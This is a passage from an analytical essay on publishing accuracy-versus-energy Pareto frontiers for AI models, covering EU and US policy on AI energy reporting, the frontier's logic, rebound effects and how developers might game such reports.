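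The Commission has known about the gap for years. Irina Orssich, one of its AI policy officials, said that energy use came up in the negotiations over the Act but "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024). Kilian Gross of the AI Office said at the same event that once there was a methodology, the Commission could put it in a delegated act, which fills in the details of an EU law.

A Member of the European Parliament then complained that the Code seemed to exempt developers from a duty that the Act imposes. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. She has since closed it with encouragement, which doesn't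 bind the Commission. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome on 8 October.

The Commission has ordered a study on measuring the energy use and emissions of AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the results could lead to a measurement framework and a label, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the AI Act.

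The EU has moved faster on data centres. In September 2026 the Commission approved a scheme that rates their energy efficiency, subject to a two-month comment period for the Parliament and Council (Telecompaper, *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*). Minimum performance rules are due in 2027 (Euronews, *EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use*, 2026). The ratings could help a reader choose a PUE to apply to a model's energy figure, but they don't measure the model's own energy use.

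#### The US bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, a bill in the US Congress, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. Its guidelines would have to cover measures including electricity use, PUE, "performance per watt" and "carbon intensity per task".

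The last two items fall short of what a frontier needs because the bill applies them to data centres, not models, and doesn't cover accuracy. A 50 MW site at full load uses 438 GWh in a year. If it runs dozens of models and trains new ones, its annual total is almost no help in working out how much energy any one of them uses. An average per task would have the same problem, since a task could be a one-line answer or an hour of programming.

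A more promising part of the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology convene a consortium, with members from industry, universities, local governments, Tribes and civil society. Its goals would include consistent, comparable reporting on the impacts of AI models over their whole life, and open-source measurement tools. The consortium could recommend reporting energy per task alongside accuracy, but the bill doesn't require it to.

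The bill is a long way from becoming law. Its House version dates from 8 June 2026 and its Senate version from the next day. The House version went to the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports no progress since, as of 27 November. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce this one. Its chances may be better in the new House, where Democrats will have a majority. A 2024 version would have set up only a voluntary system.

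The premise is true for open models and mostly false for closed ones, and neither law would soon change that. Anyone who publishes a frontier should state that it covers only the measured models.

### No single exchange rate has authority

Economists could object that watt-hours already have a value, given by the price of electricity plus the charge some governments put on carbon emissions. They could argue for using that value for everyone.

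The price of energy is only half of an exchange rate. Written out, the rate is

λ = cost of a watt-hour / value of one point of accuracy

and the lower half depends on what a mistake costs the user. Take the choice between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on the medical questions, where the larger model was worth its extra electricity if a wrong answer cost more than about $0.00005. A carbon price of $100 a tonne, at the world average of 435 g/kWh, adds 4.35 cents to each kilowatt-hour, or about a fifth. That raises the threshold to about $0.00006. The cost of a wrong answer, meanwhile, can range from nothing for a student's practice quiz to thousands of dollars in a clinic. The carbon price settles the part of the rate on which users already roughly agree.

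This reply raises a harder objection. If the threshold is a small fraction of a cent, nearly everyone who cares about the answer is above it. Users whose exchange rates differ by a factor of a million may still all do best with the most accurate model, as Zellinger and Thomson concluded for most meaningful work. In that case the rest of the frontier matters little in practice.

The objection is largely right for short answers, but it gets weaker as tasks get longer. Kimi K3's extra 725 Wh per agent task costs 14.5 cents at $0.20 per kWh and raises accuracy by four points, so it is worth the money only if a failed task costs more than about $3.60. A failure would easily cost a law firm that much, but it might not cost that much to someone who uses an agent to sort old photographs. Customers who buy tokens also pay for hardware and profit, so their threshold is higher. Energy can also be limited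 regardless of its price. A phone's battery holds a fixed number of watt-hours, and a data centre with a full grid connection can't buy more power this year.

The premise therefore holds, though it matters more for agents, small devices and bulk work than for most questions people type into a chatbot. A company or government that has settled on a carbon price can still apply it to a published frontier, but a reader can't recover accuracy and energy from a score that merges them.

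### What the frontier keeps and drops

The step from different exchange rates to the Pareto frontier has a short proof. Let v(a, e) be the value that a user puts on a model with accuracy a and energy use e. Assume only that v goes up when accuracy rises and energy stays the same, and goes down when energy rises and accuracy stays the same. If model A dominates model B, then

v(a(A), e(A)) ≥ v(a(B), e(A)) ≥ v(a(B), e(B))

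The first step holds because A is at least as accurate as B, and the second because A uses no more energy. Since A is strictly better on one of the two, at least one step is a strict inequality, so the user prefers A. B therefore can't be the first choice of any such user, whether their exchange rate between accuracy and energy is fixed or varies.

Each model on the frontier is also the lowest-energy choice for some possible user, namely one who needs at least that model's accuracy. Any other model that met this requirement with the same energy or less would either dominate the frontier model, which is impossible, or tie with it on both measures. Ties aside, the frontier is therefore the shortest list certain to include every such user's first choice.

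The proof covers every user who likes accuracy and dislikes energy use, including unreasonable ones, so TinyLlama got onto a frontier even though its test scores were no better than guessing. To keep only the models that reasonable users might choose, a publisher has to say what is reasonable. For example, if every clinic's exchange rate were below 0.5 points per watt-hour on the medical test, only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B would remain. Shortening a frontier this way is defensible as long as the publisher states the limit.

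A more serious gap is that v has only two inputs. Suppose that a hospital's lawyers object to the licence on the Llama models. Three of the four models on the medical frontier are Llamas, so a report that listed only the frontier would leave the hospital with Qwen3-14B. But when the frontier is recalculated without the Llamas, it has six models:

| Model | Energy (Wh) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
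| Gemma-3-270M | 15 | 24.89 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22 | 48.73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23 | 54.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 68.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 69.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 | 74.73 |

With Qwen3-4B, the hospital would come within about six points of Qwen3-14B for roughly half the energy, but the short report would not have shown this option. The same problem arises when an organisation can't send its data to an outside service or has limited memory. The frontier has to be drawn only from models that meet every yes-or-no requirement.

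Latency is a matter of degree, so it can go on a third axis, though this makes the frontier longer. Safety is the hardest case. Suppose a developer adds a second model to screen a chatbot's answers for dangerous advice. If the screening doesn't change the test score, the safer system has the same accuracy but uses more energy, so the unscreened version dominates it. On a plot of accuracy and energy alone, the screening would look like waste. Setting a minimum safety standard for entry avoids this, provided that each system's energy figure includes the energy used to meet the standard.

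The premise is sound for users who care only about accuracy and energy, but dropping the models off the frontier is bad advice for everyone else. A report should mark the frontier and still publish every model's figures, preferably in a form that lets readers filter the models and redraw the frontier.

### Do reports change choices?

The evidence for the last premise is thin. The most direct test is the Colosseum, an online tool from the ML.ENERGY group. According to the University of Michigan's *Power-hungry AI*, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The tool then reveals the models' names and relative energy use, and the user can revise the choice. Jiachen Liu, a doctoral student on the project, said the aim was to learn how users balance response quality against energy use, but the article gives no results.

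Even good results from this design would need careful reading. Inviting people to reconsider right beside an energy figure hints at the expected answer. A control group that could reconsider without seeing energy figures would show how many people change their minds anyway. The tool also puts two answers side by side, while most people see one answer and never learn what a smaller model would have written. Still, the tool could show how exchange rates between answer quality and energy vary among real users, which nobody else has data on. Each person's choice to keep or give up the higher-energy answer puts a limit on their rate.

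The AI Energy Score is modelled on household energy labels, but evidence from those labels would apply only partly to AI. An inefficient fridge adds to its owner's electricity bills for years, whereas someone who picks an inefficient chatbot usually pays the same subscription as before, so the label would have to rely on the user's conscience or an employer's rules. Companies may be a better audience. Sustainable AI Group developed its estimates with firms such as Etsy that want to account for the emissions of their AI use. This is evidence that companies want the figures, but not that the figures change their choices.

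A second kind of evidence is how much energy switching would save. For each of 14 common tasks, from translation to image classification, Da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, compared the best-performing model with a smaller one that scored nearly as well. On average, the smaller model used 65.8% less energy and scored 3.9% lower. They calculated that if everyone using a larger model than the efficient one switched to it, AI's energy use would fall by 27.8%, or 31.9 TWh worldwide in 2025, about the output of five nuclear reactors.

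Surprisingly, average accuracy would rise by 4%. Some of the most popular models were larger and less accurate than the efficient model, and people kept using them out of habit or because they knew the brand. This is the study's best support for frontier reporting, since it suggests that many people run models that a frontier would show to be poor choices.

The 27.8% figure is much less reliable. It is an average of the savings on each task, weighted by how often people downloaded models for that task from Hugging Face. A download can lead to one query or a billion. Tasks also differ in how much energy they use, which can distort an average of percentages. If two tasks have equal downloads, one saves 10% and the other 80%, and the first uses 100 times as much energy, the average saving is 45% but the saving in total energy is about 11%. For models they couldn't measure, da Silva Barros and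 colleagues estimated energy from the number of parameters, which only weakly predicted measured energy in Yang and Armour's tests of LLMs.

The calculation also assumes that everybody switches. If only typical users accounting for a tenth of all use switched, the saving would be about 3 TWh. It is also uncertain whether reports would push people towards smaller models. The same study found that energy use would rise by 111% if everyone moved to the best-performing model for each task. Many people now use small, dated models such as BERT, which scores 30% lower than the best models for classifying text. A frontier plot would show them how much accuracy they were missing, and some would switch to larger, more accurate models.

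Reports might have more influence on the people who build models. Schwartz and colleagues argued that if the field accepted efficiency as a measure of success, researchers could work on it and get credit for it. A model that comes second in accuracy with a tenth of the winner's energy gets no credit for the savings on an accuracy leaderboard, but it would appear on the frontier. This seems the most plausible way for frontiers to matter, though it remains an argument about incentives. Developers were already making small, efficient image classifiers to run on phones and cheap GPUs before frontier plots became common.

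### The rebound effect

If models use less energy per task, people may use them for more tasks. This is the rebound effect, and in the worst case it raises total energy use. When energy per task falls by a fraction s, the number of tasks has to grow by s / (1 − s) to cancel the saving. For a 27.8% cut, that is 38.5% more tasks.

How much use grows depends on how strongly it responds to price. Economists describe this with an elasticity, written η here. An elasticity of 1 means that a small percentage fall in price raises use by about the same percentage. If the price per task falls in proportion to the energy per task, then

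new total energy = (1 − s)^(1 − η) × old total energy

With the 27.8% cut:

| Elasticity of use (η) | Change in total energy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −27.8% |
| 0.5 | −15.0% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | +17.7% |
| 2 | +38.5% |

A proportional fall in price is a strong assumption. If electricity made up a tenth of the price and nothing else changed, the price would fall by only 2.8%. Even with an elasticity of 2, use would grow by less than 6%, and the saving would shrink only from 27.8 points to 23.6. For smaller models, the fall in price is probably between these two cases, because they use less chip time as well as less electricity.

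The history is consistent with a large rebound but doesn't prove one. According to the findings in the US bill, AI's energy consumption is increasing despite more efficient models and hardware, and the bill would order an EPA study that covers rebound effects. But demand for AI might have grown just as fast without those efficiency gains. Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between the release date of the most capable models and their energy use, possibly because developers use each efficiency gain for larger models or longer reasoning, which would be a rebound on the developers' side.

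Rebound is a good reason not to present frontier reporting as a climate policy, and it makes the 31.9 TWh an upper limit at best, but it doesn't justify withholding the figures. Someone who switches to a smaller model because they care about energy has no obvious motive to run it more often, and extra use is worth something to the people who choose it. A government that wants to limit total energy use needs a policy that acts on the total, such as a carbon price or a cap.

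### Gaming

Once a place on the frontier is worth having, developers will try to get one without improving their models. The easiest way is to choose a favorable benchmark. Suppose that accuracy and energy use are unrelated, and that a model has the 20th-lowest energy use of 39. It is on the frontier if it is the most accurate of the 20 models that use the least energy, which has a 5% chance. A developer who runs ten independent benchmarks has a 40% chance that the model qualifies on at least one, and can publish only that result. Real benchmarks overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but developers would have the same incentive to choose among them.

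A subtler trick is to take the two numbers from different set-ups. A developer could make a model look far better than it is by reporting its accuracy with reasoning beside its energy use without reasoning. Measuring energy at a batch size that no real service could offer would have a similar effect. Developers can also enter dozens of slightly different configurations and rely on measurement error to put a few of them on the frontier.

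Accuracy leaderboards are open to some of the same tricks, but an energy axis stops developers from raising a score with a huge amount of undisclosed computation. Most of the other tricks have known remedies. An independent tester can run every model on the same tasks and measure accuracy and energy in the same run. Each developer can declare a limited number of configurations beforehand. Companies with closed models could take part through the AI Energy Score project's sealed container, if they agreed to it. Self-reported points call for the same caution as estimates, and plots should label them as self-reported.

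A frontier is also harder to manipulate than a score that depends on the spread of results among the tested models, because adding a dominated model doesn't change the frontier.

The premise that reports change behaviour is the least certain of the six, but the argument doesn't need it if the conclusion is more modest. Researchers don't have to show that readers will act on an accuracy score before publishing it. They publish it because a claim that one model is better than another is incomplete without it. If the two models use very different amounts of energy, the claim is also incomplete without their energy use.
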